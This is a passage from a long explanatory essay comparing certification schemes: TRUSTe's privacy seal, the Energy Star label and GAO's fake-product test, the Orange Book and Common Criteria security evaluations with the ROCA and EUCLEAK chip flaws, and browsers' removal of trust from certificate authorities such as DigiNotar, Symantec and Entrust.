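TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). It paid $200,000, which is less than $200 for each missed review. The order barred it from misrepresenting its certification process, its corporate status or who belonged to its programmes. It also had to give the FTC more detail about its children's privacy programme and keep records of that programme for ten years. The FTC could seek up to $16,000 for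 each later violation. Consumer and child-health groups commented on the settlement, but the FTC made it final without changes in March 2015, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

These terms governed what TRUSTe told people about its checks. They did not make its requirements stricter, and TRUSTe did not have to publish how many members failed.

TRUSTe's next problem came from its children's programme. Under American law on children's online privacy, the FTC can approve private schemes whose members gain protection from enforcement actions, and TRUSTe ran one of them. A poor check in this programme therefore did more damage than one on an ordinary shopping site. In April 2017 TRUSTe settled allegations by New York's attorney general that it had not properly verified that children's websites were free of third-party tracking software (Hunton's *Privacy Compliance Company Agrees to a Settlement*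 (2017)). The attorney general also alleged that TRUSTe had failed to tell some clients about most or all of the tracking technologies involved, according to MediaPost's *TRUSTe Settles Probe Over Children's Privacy Certifications*.

### How Energy Star worked before 2011

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started Energy Star in 1992 as a label for efficient computers and monitors, and the Department of Energy joined in 1996. By 2009 manufacturers had qualified over 40,000 models in more than 60 categories. A labelled product was supposed to use less energy, generally 10% to 25% less, than the federal minimum standard allowed.

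To use the Energy Star label, a manufacturer signed a partnership agreement, filled in a form with a model's energy data and certified that the model met the specification. It also had to submit results from an accredited laboratory for a few products, such as compact fluorescent bulbs, but not for refrigerators. Officials relied on competitors to test one another's products and report cheating, and this sometimes worked. After rivals complained about how LG tested its refrigerators, the Department of Energy reached an agreement with the company in 2008 and later ordered it to take the label off some models.

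EPA itself tested no Energy Star products from 1992 to 2001 and only 244 models from 2002 to 2009. Its inspector general found no evidence in 2007 that self-certification was effective. In 2008 the magazine Consumer Reports criticised the programme's lax standards and reliance on self-policing.

By then a lot of money depended on the label. Federal agencies had to buy Energy Star products or others that the Department of Energy designated as efficient. Buyers of many labelled products could claim tax credits, and in 2009 the government set aside nearly $300 million for state rebates on efficient appliances.

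### Twenty invented products

Senator Susan Collins asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to find out whether a dishonest company could get the Energy Star label. The GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes the investigation, which ran from June 2009 to March 2010. Investigators invented four manufacturers and gave each a website, a rented mailbox and a mobile phone number. All four became Energy Star partners within two weeks. Nobody from the programme phoned them or visited their addresses.

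The investigators then submitted 20 fictitious products with claimed energy figures that met the specifications. The programme certified 15, rejected two and had not responded on the other three when the investigation ended.

The best-known fake product was a petrol-powered alarm clock. Its application form gave the model name as Black Gold, described the clock as "surprisingly quiet" and listed its dimensions as 18 by 15 by 10 inches, the size of a small generator. Officials told GAO that the online system flagged only unusual energy data, so probably nobody had read the description. The system approved a computer monitor in 30 minutes. A "room air cleaner" won approval in 11 days, although the photograph on its maker's website showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips stuck to it. Officials asked for confirmation of a dehumidifier claimed to be 20% more efficient than any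 on the market, but accepted an email from the invented manufacturer.

The results look different when divided by whether the programme required independent verification:

| Independent verification required? | Submitted | Certified | Rejected | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 16 | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| Yes | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Where the programme took the manufacturer's word, it approved every product on which it reached a decision. Officials rejected a ventilating fan after the designated testing body told them it had never tested the fan, and a fluorescent bulb because no designated laboratory had certified it. The one product approved despite a verification rule was the air cleaner, which had to meet a UL safety standard. The investigators left the space for the UL file number blank and, when officials asked about it, replied by email that the product met the standard. The officials did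 not check with UL. The requirement for outside evidence therefore worked only when somebody checked that the evidence existed.

Real companies found two of the invented firms on Energy Star's website and sent them inquiries. One wanted to place large recurring orders for a power adapter. The companies had apparently taken the listings as proof that the manufacturers were genuine.

GAO's test showed that an applicant could get the label by lying, but not how many real manufacturers did. It also couldn't assess the checks on products already on sale, because GAO's products were never sold.

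### The 2011 reform

The undercover test did not start the reform. EPA and the Department of Energy had agreed on compulsory testing in September 2009, after years of critical reports, and were still working out the details when GAO published. The alarm clock made the weakness famous. The GAO's *Energy Star* (2011) describes the new rules, which took effect on 1 January 2011:

1. A laboratory that EPA recognises tests the product.
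2. A certifier, which EPA must also recognise, reviews the results and certifies the product before the manufacturer can label it. Laboratories and certifiers both need accreditation.
3. Every year, each certifier re-tests a percentage of the models it has certified. It picks at least half at random and the rest for reasons such as past failures, high sales or a competitor's request.
4. Where possible the certifier takes the re-test samples from shops or warehouses. It may not let the manufacturer choose them.
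5. The certifier reports a failure to EPA within two days, the manufacturer has 20 days to respond, and EPA decides whether to disqualify the model.

The re-tests allow for some variation between units of the same model. If the manufacturer originally qualified a model by testing several units, the certifier obtains four units and tests one. If that unit meets the requirement or misses it by less than 5%, the certifier stops there. Otherwise it tests the other three and applies a statistical rule. A model that qualified on a single unit gets no such tolerance.

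Manufacturers pay for both certification and re-tests, so Energy Star remained an issuer-pays scheme. Certifiers also re-test products they certified themselves, so the re-tests are not fully independent, because a failure is awkward for both the certifier and its client. EPA reduced this problem by requiring random selection for re-tests and deciding disqualifications itself. The Department of Energy also paid for its own tests of some of the same products.

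EPA also tightened the specifications, because buyers learn little from a label that nearly every product carries. It estimated that more than 87% of standard-sized dishwashers would meet the specification set in 2008, and replaced it with one it expected 21% to meet.

### How many products fail now

Since the reform, outsiders have been able to see failures by year. Beveridge & Diamond's *ENERGY STAR Disqualifications on the Rise*, an article by a law firm, gives these counts of disqualified products:

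| Year | Lighting | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 127 | 31 |
| 2011 | 178 | 22 |
| 2012 | 277 | 46 |
| 2013 | 202 | 36 |
| 2014 | 96 | 51 |
| 2015 | 101 | 169 |

Counts like these rise when certifiers test more models or EPA enforces more strictly, and the firm suspected stricter enforcement in 2015, so compliance rates are more useful. ACHR News, a trade publication, put average compliance at 93% for 2012. In 2023 certifiers re-tested 1,218 models and EPA disqualified 74, a compliance rate of 94% (EPA (2024)). That is about the same as in 2012, although the specifications had become stricter in some categories.

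The true share of labelled products that miss the standard could be lower than 6%, because certifiers choose some models to test on suspicion that they will fail. It could also be higher, because re-testing by the same procedure would not catch a manufacturer that uses a product's computer controls to manipulate its energy use during tests. Consumer Reports and the Department of Energy's inspector general had found before the reform that manufacturers could do this. UL's follow-up visits similarly did not catch Federal Pacific.

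Bulbs have done worse than other products. EPA introduced extra oversight for bulb brands whose suppliers had high failure rates, according to its *Integrity Efforts for ENERGY STAR Products*. EPA ended the specifications for lamps and light fittings in 2024.

### Why Energy Star recovered and TRUSTe did not

Electricity is easier to measure than privacy, which partly explains the difference between the two marks. Any competent laboratory can buy a refrigerator and meter it, and a rival manufacturer has good reason to pay for the test, whereas outsiders cannot easily see whom a website sells addresses to. But TRUSTe could have screened all of its roughly 1,500 members for the behaviour that Edelman found, since SiteAdvisor's robots had tested half a million sites for spam and spyware.

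Ownership mattered more. EPA owns the Energy Star trademark and in 2011 ran its part of the programme on about $53 million from Congress, so it lost no fees when a product failed, whereas TRUSTe lost a paying client each time it expelled one. But public ownership alone did not make EPA strict. The programme had run largely on self-certification for 18 years when EPA's inspector general concluded in 2010 that it had been trying to maximise the number of qualified products at the expense of efficiency.

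EPA changed its behaviour because others could hold it accountable for the results. Congress funded the programme, a senator could ask GAO to investigate, and inspectors general inside both agencies kept publishing criticism. Once EPA decided to act, it rewrote the partnership agreement and required every manufacturer to sign up again by 30 November 2010. TRUSTe's critics had much less power over it. Esther Dyson, one of its founders, said it lacked the "moral courage" to criticise violations. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that also helped to found it, told the FTC in 1999 that it was time to move away from strict self-regulation. Neither could make TRUSTe change. The FTC could, but its 2014 charges came eight years after Edelman's study and concerned false statements by TRUSTe, not weak standards.

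Buyers also behaved differently. Governments bought Energy Star products in bulk and paid rebates on them, so they had money at stake when a label was false. Many manufacturers told GAO that they could not sell in many markets without the label. Some complained about the cost of testing and the lack of an independent body to hear appeals when EPA disqualified a product, and a few considered taking part less. Yet by May 2011 EPA had received about 10,000 newly certified products. The government did not track how many manufacturers left, but those that stayed evidently still found the stricter label worth paying for.

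Websites had no such reason to accept stricter tests. A visitor who received hundreds of emails after filling in a form could rarely connect them to a failure by TRUSTe, and visitors didn't pay for the seal, so they had no payment to withhold. The history of BBBOnLine suggests that a stricter seal would struggle to grow. It required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and examined them in more detail, for a similar maximum fee. By the time of Edelman's paper, it had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applications. It then closed its privacy programme to new applicants, while TRUSTe, which had the easier test, kept its members.

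Energy Star's testing rules still depend on which agency runs the programme. EPA's *ENERGY STAR Verification Testing by Product Category*, updated in January 2026, requires certifiers to re-test at least 10% of models in categories such as boilers. Later that year, an agreement between EPA and the Department of Energy documented the transfer of the programme's leadership to the department, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). EPA had made testing compulsory through its trademark and partnership agreements, without statutory power to enforce the programme's requirements. The department could relax the rules in the same way.

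## Computer security evaluation: from the Orange Book to the Common Criteria

Energy Star's laboratories only had to measure how much electricity a product uses. Security can't be measured as directly. Testers can prove a computer insecure by breaking into it, but if they fail, they have shown only that they could not do it in the time available. Governments started grading the security of commercial computers anyway, because they wanted to keep military secrets on them. The United States published its grading scale in the Orange Book in 1983. The Common Criteria, an international standard, replaced it from 1999 and is still in use.

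### The Orange Book

In the late 1960s American defence agencies began to buy computers that many people could use at once, some of whom lacked clearance for everything on the machine. In 1970 a panel of experts told the Department of Defense that existing technology could not protect secrets from users without the necessary clearance. The department funded several attempts to build a system that could, but some lost their backing before they were finished. In the late 1970s it decided instead to publish security criteria, evaluate commercial products against them and let computer companies build the systems.

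*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) is a participant's account of this history. Lipner worked on the Air Force's early projects, reviewed the Orange Book before publication and later led Microsoft's secure-development programme. Although he has worked on both sides of evaluation, his account leans towards the vendors' view.

The Orange Book graded products from D, the lowest class, to A1. The table shows how many evaluations ended in each class above D, counting new versions of the same product separately.

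| Class | What it added | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users can control who reads their files | 1 |
| C2 | Finer control, and a record of who did what | 32 |
| B1 | Labels such as "Secret", which the system enforces whatever users want | 28 |
| B2 | A more rigorous structure, and a formal model of the security rules | 6 |
| B3 | A security core small enough to analyse and test completely | 5 |
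| A1 | Mathematical verification of the design | 4 |

A centre inside the National Security Agency ran the evaluations, using staff from government and government-funded research institutes. These evaluators had to apply the Orange Book to products its writers had not considered, and the results often surprised vendors. A 1982 draft had named IBM's access-control product RACF as a candidate for C2, but in 1984 the evaluators gave it C1. People at the time attributed this to the lack of a control to stop new files from containing data left over from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought the control would slow the machine too much. A competing product included it and got C2.

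Evaluators also demanded design documents for C2 products that vendors believed the Orange Book did not require. Vendors hired people to write these documents, and their developers didn't use them. In the online forum where the two sides argued, a 1988 entry defined "security relevant" as anything "the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

The centre expected vendors to start at C2 and move up as customers came to want labelled systems, but few customers did. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had passed at B2 or above. Digital Equipment cancelled a high-security evaluation that year because the market was too small, and IBM gave its B2 system to a consulting firm rather than keep selling it. Even the military had trouble with labels. In a Naval Research Laboratory experiment, a military email system that enforced them strictly was almost unusable.

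The government then created demand with a 1987 policy, with the slogan "C2 by '92", that required agencies handling national security information to use C2 systems. Vendors completed 16 evaluations from 1984 to 1989 and 47 from 1990 to 1995. O'Reilly's *Appendix C. The Orange Book, FIPS PUBS, and the Common Criteria* says that a standard becomes important quickly when the government that wrote it is also one of the largest customers. The policy had little effect at the top of the scale, where no vendor started a new product at B2 or above.

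### How a Common Criteria evaluation works

The American centre accepted only American vendors, so other countries set up their own schemes. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom published joint criteria in 1990, and a vendor that sold on both sides of the Atlantic needed two evaluations. The Common Criteria, which governments signed in 1999, replaced both the American and the European criteria. By Lipner's count, 17 countries were running evaluations in the mid-2010s and nine more accepted the results.

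An evaluation runs as follows:

1. The vendor writes a security target. This document names the product and version, describes the threats and the conditions of use, and lists the security functions that the vendor claims.
2. The vendor usually bases the target on a protection profile, a ready-made set of requirements for one type of product. The profile for web browsers covers secure handling of cookies, deletion of browsing data and isolation of the process that displays pages, according to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019).
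3. The target also sets the evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7. Higher levels require more design documents, analysis and testing.
4. The vendor hires an accredited private laboratory and supplies it with evidence. The laboratory checks the product against the security target.
5. A national body certifies the product on the basis of the laboratory's evaluation. It publishes the certificate, the security target and a report.
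6. Other member countries recognise the certificate up to an agreed level.

A certificate that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI, 2026) issued for an Infineon chip shows how the roles are divided. Infineon applied, the laboratory TÜV Informationstechnik in Essen evaluated the chip, and BSI signed the certificate. The chip passed at EAL5 with some stricter additions, but the international arrangement recognises the certificate only up to EAL2. BSI also issued it under the European Union's own scheme, EUCC, which applies across the EU. The EAL2 limit therefore matters mainly outside the EU, where the arrangement does not oblige governments to accept the deeper checks.

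Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) write in *sec-certs* that a certificate takes months or even years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Small vendors may not be able to afford that. Janovsky and colleagues also object that the vendor pays the laboratory, which creates a conflict of interest. The national body is there to counter this, whereas TRUSTe both judged websites and sold them the seal. Outsiders cannot check how well this safeguard works, because laboratories often keep their steps, tools and results confidential. The same laboratory usually does the later re-evaluations too.

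### What a high assurance level measures

An assurance level describes how deeply the laboratory checked the vendor's claims, not how hard the product is to attack. Two products at EAL4 have been checked to the same depth, but one may claim far more than the other. A vendor can also make the evaluation easier by assuming favourable conditions.

An EAL4 evaluation of Microsoft Windows assumed that its users were well managed and not hostile. The certification report for a network camera stated that attackers "have no chance to connect any malicious devices" to the camera's local network. Janovsky and colleagues concluded that the laboratory had probably not tested the camera's network interface, where many buyers would expect an attack. At the highest levels, the standard requires a mathematical proof about the specification, but no proof that the finished software follows it.

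UL itself wrote the requirements for circuit breakers, so every labelled breaker had to trip under the same overload. Under the Common Criteria, a buyer has to read the security target to learn what the vendor promised. Security targets are public but long and technical, and few buyers can judge which threats a vendor has left out.

Janovsky and colleagues tested whether products that undergo deeper evaluation are more secure. They used software to collect the records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates and match the products to the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's list of known flaws. They excluded smart cards because that industry rarely reports flaws there. Products with higher assurance levels did not have detectably fewer known flaws, but their flaws were somewhat less severe on average. The rank correlation between level and severity was −0.28, where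 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. Six of nine more specific assurance requirements, including independent testing and vulnerability assessment, showed a similar link.

This is modest evidence that checking more deeply helps. Vendors that pay for a higher level may have been more careful to begin with, and the study cannot separate that from the effect of the checking. The most common weaknesses in certified products, such as mishandled memory and unchecked input, were much the same as those other researchers had found in open-source software.

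### Patches and the certified version

UL required manufacturers to consult it before changing a labelled design, even to improve it. Software makers can't wait for such a consultation, because people keep finding flaws in products already on sale. A Common Criteria certificate covers one fixed configuration. When the vendor releases a patch, the customer must choose between the certified version, with a flaw that attackers now know about, and a patched version that the certificate doesn't cover. An AI agent whose developer keeps updating it raises the same difficulty.

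Known flaws in certified products are common enough for this to matter. Janovsky and colleagues linked at least one flaw to 362 of the certified products, or 7%. That is a lower bound, because their software could match only 13% of certificates to any product in the database. About 59% of the flaws became public after certification, and the rest were already public. Vendors may have fixed the earlier ones before certification, but the published documents don't show which patches were in the copy the laboratory tested.

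The standard's remedy is the maintenance update, which extends a certificate to a product with minor changes without a full new evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 updates for products with flaws found after certification. One left the vulnerable feature in place and revised the user guide so that the feature stayed switched off. Another, three years after certification, fixed three flaws that were already public when the product was certified. Several dismissed a flaw as outside the scope of the evaluation, with the reasons given only in a confidential report.

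Certificates also rarely seem to end because of a flaw. Janovsky and colleagues found 43 that had lasted less than a year, which suggests early withdrawal, but only two of those products had a publicly known flaw. The archive does not record why a certificate ended, so a relying party cannot tell a revocation from an ordinary expiry.

### ROCA: at least five years in certified chips

Vendors often submit smart cards and other security chips for evaluation at high assurance levels, so these products are a good test of what deep evaluation catches. In January 2017 researchers from Masaryk University in Czechia, with colleagues in Britain and Italy, found a serious flaw in a software library that Infineon's chips used to generate keys for RSA, a widely used method of signing and encrypting data. Each RSA user has a public key, which anyone may see, and a private key, which proves the user's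 identity. Because of the flaw, an attacker could work out the private key from the public key and then impersonate the user.

Nemec, Sys and colleagues told Infineon about the flaw in February 2017 and disclosed it publicly in October under the name ROCA. They wrote in *ROCA* (2017) that it had been present since at least 2012 in devices certified at EAL5 and above. They estimated that breaking a key of one commonly used type would cost at most about $40,000 in rented computing. They confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys, and their full paper, *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017), estimated that at least tens of millions of devices were affected.

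The laboratories missed the flaw even though the faulty code was within the scope of their evaluations, because certificates for Infineon chips listed the library by version number. The researchers found the flaw by analysing a large number of keys that the cards had produced, without taking the chips or the software apart.

The flaw passed through so many evaluations because certificates build on one another. The maker of an identity card, for example, can rely on its chip's certificate and have only the rest of the card examined. Janovsky and colleagues linked 16 certificates directly to ROCA and found 119 more that referred to those 16. Some products covered by the 119 may not have used the faulty function, so 119 is an upper estimate for this group.

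The affected products included Estonia's national identity card, which citizens use to sign documents and vote online. An Austrian health-service provider had reported the problem in a memo that went to all EU members in June 2017. The memo named two smart-card products and the company that assembled them, but not Infineon. Estonia's card used a different certified chip with the same library, and the government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before local elections. According to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017), the government blocked the affected cards on 3 November and replaced their digital credentials, and officials had seen no sign of identity theft.

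Arne Ansper (2017) gave a talk in Estonia that month with a slide headed "Certified is not Secure", and said that certification does not promise security against known and unknown threats. This describes the standard accurately, but it does not reassure a government that chose a certified chip because it could not evaluate one itself. There had also been an earlier case in 2013, when Bernstein and colleagues broke 184 keys from Taiwanese citizens' smart cards, which the issuer and manufacturer had both advertised as passing stringent certification.

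### EUCLEAK: 14 years and about 80 evaluations

In September 2024 Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab described another flaw in Infineon's software. He said it had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels. The best-known affected product was the YubiKey 5, a small device that people plug into a computer to prove their identity when logging in. An attacker could copy its secret key and make a clone. Kondziela (2025) reports in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* that the security firm NCC Group later worked to reproduce Roche's result.

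EUCLEAK was far less dangerous than ROCA for most people, because the attacker needed the device itself, expensive equipment and considerable skill. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, called the risk low. According to heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack*, the first customers to ask for replacements said Yubico had turned them down, although the company said it would decide case by case. BSI said that German identity documents did not use the affected combination of chip and software.

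Evaluators had examined the same products repeatedly. The sec-certs database, which Janovsky's team runs, lists five certificates for one affected family of Infineon chips, dated 2018, 2019, 2020, 2021 and 2023. None of those evaluations led to a public warning about the flaw. BSI certified the family again on 28 October 2024, about eight weeks after Roche published, and once more in 2026. In 2025 it also issued a new certificate, the eighth version, for another family on Roche's list (BSI 2025).

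The clearest record of a repair concerns TPMs, the chips that store keys inside personal computers. Heise online's *EUCLEAK* reported that BSI had issued three new certificates for Infineon TPMs with corrected software while it was still reviewing other products based on Infineon chips. A new certificate gives buyers of the corrected product some information, but it does nothing for devices already in use. BSI said that some products could be updated, that others might need "risk management", and that manufacturers would inform their customers if necessary.

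### Fixed profiles in America, EUCC in Europe

The United States had given up on deep evaluation for ordinary software before either flaw became public. From the late 1990s independent researchers demonstrated flaws in commercial products, and evaluated products fared no better than the rest. From 2005 some national schemes questioned the process. Lipner writes that the members eventually concluded that detailed examination, with its design documents, brought no benefit. They moved towards profiles that specify a product's security features narrowly, along with the tests that verify them. In early 2014 the American scheme stated that broad evaluation of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify its cost.

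A fixed profile partly solves the problem with vendors' own claims. Every product in a category faces the same requirements and tests, so buyers can compare products and a laboratory has less room to be lenient. But a laboratory that follows a list of tests finds only the flaws the list covers. For example, a ROCA key signs and encrypts correctly, so it would pass a functional test. The approach also resembles the preset classes of the Orange Book. *Musings on a Book of Orange* (2013), a practitioner's retrospective, calls those classes well thought out but says they suited few products beyond the kind they were written for.

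The European Union kept the high levels and replaced the national schemes' separate rules with a common scheme, EUCC, which is still based on the Common Criteria. The EU adopted the EUCC regulation in January 2024, and it has applied since February 2025. Private certifiers can issue certificates at the "substantial" level, but ordinarily only a national authority can issue them at the "high" level, as BSI explains in a certification report. The developer, vendor or distributor still applies for the certificate.

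Certificates under the new rules were appearing by 2026, including the Infineon certificate with the Essen laboratory. That certificate is at the "high" level and covers the same chip family that sec-certs lists five times before EUCLEAK. The new scheme therefore relies on much the same kind of laboratory examination as the old one. Evaluators can now look for EUCLEAK, but they learned about it from an outside researcher.

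### Who wanted the certificates

Lipner concludes that the Orange Book's drawbacks outweighed its benefits. Government was too small a market to change how vendors built their products, and neither commercial nor government customers valued the specific changes the Orange Book required. He acknowledges that most large vendors added the controls required for C2, and that these are common today, but considers it an open question whether the vendors would have added them anyway. The charge that government purchasing kept evaluation alive is therefore largely right for operating systems. The number of evaluations rose when agencies had to buy C2 products, and work at the higher classes stopped when no such rule supported it.

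Smart cards offer better evidence that evaluation improves security. People who attack them for a living regard them as hard targets. Attacking a commercial security chip directly is usually very difficult, so the researchers who broke Google's Titan security key in 2021 first practised on similar cards they could control, which they found using public certification reports. The EUCLEAK attack also took rare skill and equipment. This fits the claim that years of adversarial testing by laboratories made the chips tougher, but none of these studies compared evaluated chips with similar unevaluated ones. The public flaw database can't show whether evaluation helped either, because Janovsky and colleagues found only two distinct smart card flaws there, one of them ROCA, and attributed the low number partly to the industry's habit of reporting flaws elsewhere.

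Demand for evaluated chips also came from outside government. The payment-card industry set up its own evaluation scheme through EMVCo. Card issuers lose money when criminals copy their cards, so, like UL's insurers, they have reason to want weak products to fail evaluation. Governments that issue identity cards have a similar stake, as Estonia discovered. Few buyers of office operating systems had such a stake. Many needed the certificate to satisfy a purchasing rule, and a vendor could satisfy that rule at C2 without making its product any harder to break into.

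## Website certificates: browsers as judges of the certifiers

Websites have certificates too, and the visitor's browser checks them. Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla (which makes Firefox) produce the browsers most people use, so these four relying parties decide for billions of people which certifiers to trust. Since 2011 they have repeatedly put certifiers out of the business by refusing to trust them.

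### What a website certificate asserts

A website certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to whoever controls a web address. A certificate authority, the certifier in this scheme, checks that the applicant controls the address, for example by asking it to place a given file on the site. The authority signs the certificate with its private key. The browser follows a chain of signatures from the site's certificate up to a root certificate on its list of trusted authorities. Most chains include an intermediate certificate, which the authority uses for daily signing so that it can lock the root's key away.

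ITLDC's *When a Certificate Authority Loses Public Trust* explains that any authority on a browser's trusted list can vouch for almost any site unless it has been technically restricted. Even if a bank buys its certificate from a careful authority, browsers would also accept a certificate for the bank's address from a careless one. An attacker who holds such a certificate and can intercept a customer's connection can pose as the bank, so the bank's safety depends on the weakest authority on the list.

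A website certificate establishes identity but not good conduct. A fraudster who registers an address resembling a bank's does control that address, so he can pass the check without lying, and his victims then have an encrypted connection to him. This promise is narrower than the one visitors read into TRUSTe's seal, but outsiders can check it because the owner of an address knows which certificates it requested.

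### The yearly audits and the DigiNotar break-in

The CA/Browser Forum, an association of authorities and browser makers, writes the shared requirements, and each browser maker adds its own. To stay on the lists, an authority must pass an audit every year. Accounting firms, which also issue SOC 2 reports, carry out WebTrust audits using criteria developed by American and Canadian accountants' organisations. Many European authorities instead use standards from ETSI, a European standards organisation. Either way, the auditor checks whether the authority followed the requirements and its own written procedures. Websites pay the authority, and the authority hires and pays the auditor, so the scheme has two layers of issuer-pays.

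DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, had passed its audits, and the Dutch government relied on it for accredited certificates for online services. A hacker got into its web servers on 17 June 2011 and reached the secure part of its network on 1 July, according to iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt*. He issued his first false certificate on 10 July. In *Black Tulip* (2012), Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues at the security firm Fox-IT counted 531 false certificates. There may have been more, because Fox-IT found serial numbers on several servers that matched nothing in DigiNotar's records, according to Threatpost's *Final Report on DigiNotar Hack Shows Total Compromise of CA Servers*.

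An attacker used a false certificate for Google's addresses to intercept the connections of people in Iran. Chrome detected the false certificate because Google had built in a short list of the authorities allowed to vouch for its sites, and DigiNotar wasn't on it. A user in Iran saw the warning and asked about it on a Google forum. The certificate became public knowledge on 29 August, and DigiNotar revoked it that evening. By then the interception had affected 298,140 internet addresses. DigiNotar had found signs of the break-in in July, and *Operation Black Tulip*, a report by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, criticises it for not promptly telling its customers or the government.

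Browser makers and the Dutch government withdrew their trust in DigiNotar, which went bankrupt in September, within weeks of the disclosure. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011) describes ordinary security failings. All the certificate servers were in one Windows domain, so one weak password gave access to all of them, and the servers Fox-IT examined had no antivirus software. The audits had not led DigiNotar to fix any of these problems.

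### Certificate Transparency

DigiNotar's false certificates came to light only because the attacker chose Google, whose own browser knew what to expect. Most site owners had no way to learn that an authority somewhere had issued a certificate in their name. Google's engineers designed Certificate Transparency to give them one. It works like this:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a near-final copy to several public logs. Google, Cloudflare, DigiCert and Let's Encrypt all run logs, according to Certera's *Chrome Policy Update 2026*.
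2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the entry.
3. The authority puts the timestamps into the finished certificate.
4. The browser looks for timestamps from logs it recognises. If they are missing, it shows the visitor a warning.
5. Site owners, or companies working for them, search the logs for certificates that nobody requested and ask the authority to revoke them.

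The logs are append-only, so nobody can secretly remove an embarrassing entry. A log computes a short fingerprint of each entry, then a fingerprint of each pair of fingerprints, and so on until one value is left for the whole log. Changing any old entry changes that final value, so anyone who kept an earlier copy can detect the tampering. Checking that a log of a billion entries contains a given entry takes only about 30 fingerprints, because doubling 1 thirty times gives roughly a billion.

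A log does not prevent false certificates, and it helps only if somebody checks it. In 2025 people noticed that Fina, a Croatian authority, had wrongly issued certificates for an internet address that Cloudflare uses. The blog Unmitigated Risk pointed out that these certificates had stayed valid for months, and that attackers can also use the logs to find the authorities with the worst record of mistakes.

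### How Google withdrew trust from Symantec

In September 2015 Google found a certificate for google.com in the logs that it had never requested. Symantec, one of the largest authorities, had issued it and said employees had created it as a test. Symantec eventually counted 164 test certificates for 76 addresses whose owners had not asked for them, and another 2,458 for addresses that nobody had registered. In response, Google required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016. Separately, Symantec decided that one of its older roots would no longer follow the shared requirements, and Google stopped trusting that root, as Sleevi (2015) announced in *Proactive measures in digital certificate security*.

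In March 2017 Sleevi, an engineer on the Chrome team, reported after a two-month investigation that Symantec had mis-issued at least 30,000 certificates. CircleID's *Google to distrust Symantec issued certificates amid misuse* (2017) also records that Symantec strongly objected, putting the number at 127 and saying no consumer had suffered harm. The two figures measure different things. Google's figure covered certificates whose checks nobody could now vouch for, whether or not their details were wrong, because Symantec had let several outside organisations issue certificates without proper oversight. Google had the better argument, since people can trust a certificate only as far as they can trust the check behind it.

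Symantec had too many customers for Google to stop trusting its certificates all at once. Google's first plan would have shortened the accepted life of those certificates with each new version of Chrome, from 33 months in Chrome 59 to nine months in Chrome 64 (Fordham University's *Google slaps Symantec for sloppy certs, slow show of SNAFUs* (2017)). After months of argument, a simpler timetable replaced this plan. Certificates issued before June 2016 stopped working first, in Chrome 66 in spring 2018 (Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018)). Outsiders knew least about these because Symantec had not yet been required to log every certificate. The rest stopped working in Chrome 70 that autumn, 19 months after Google's first announcement. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert (The SSL Store's *Official* (2017)).

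### Removals since 2024

| Authority | Google's stated reason | What Chrome did |
|---|---|---|
| Entrust (United States) | Compliance failures over six years and broken promises to improve | Rejects certificates issued after 11 November 2024 |
| Chunghwa Telecom (Taiwan) and Netlock (Hungary) | The same pattern over months and years | Rejects certificates issued after 31 July 2025 |
| Firmaprofesional (Spain) | Kept certificates for other uses under the same root as website certificates | Set a cut-off of 30 September 2026 |
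| eMudhra (India) | Private keys that anyone could guess | Blocked eight intermediate certificates on 17 October 2026 and then moved to drop the root |

For the first three rows, Google used a gentler method than it had with Symantec. Certificates that an authority issues before the cut-off keep working until they expire, and Chrome rejects only newer ones. Chrome dates each certificate by its earliest log timestamp, according to Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025). The authority can't evade the cut-off by backdating a certificate, because the logs sign the timestamps.

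Entrust's removal was the most contentious. Google concluded in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) that publicly disclosed incidents had eroded confidence in Entrust's "competence, reliability, and integrity". Entrust's chief executive, Todd Wilkinson, told customers the same day that the events had no security implications and that their certificates were secure (Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024*). Chunghwa Telecom likewise said that its removal was unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Focus Taiwan's *Google Chrome to distrust newer Chunghwa Telecom digital certificates* (2025). Google's complaint was that both companies kept breaking rules and did not improve; it had not accused either of issuing certificates to impostors.

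Firmaprofesional's offence was even less like issuing a false certificate. Chrome now requires a root to serve websites only, and seven of the company's intermediate certificates served other purposes, such as electronic signatures. None of the seven had issued a website certificate. But in the public incident report, *Firmaprofesional* (2026), an employee posting as clopez listed three messages from Chrome that the company had left unanswered while twice confirming that it would comply. The company did not ask for an exemption and moved its website certificates to DigiCert.

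### eMudhra's guessable keys

Seemingly harmless rule-breaking by an authority can be a symptom of something serious, as with the Indian authority eMudhra. On 17 October 2026 a researcher calling himself Wayne sent the browser makers a message, "We have a problem here", signed with the private keys of eight eMudhra intermediate certificates. Anyone with one of these keys could impersonate any website or service, according to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (Jackson, 2026).

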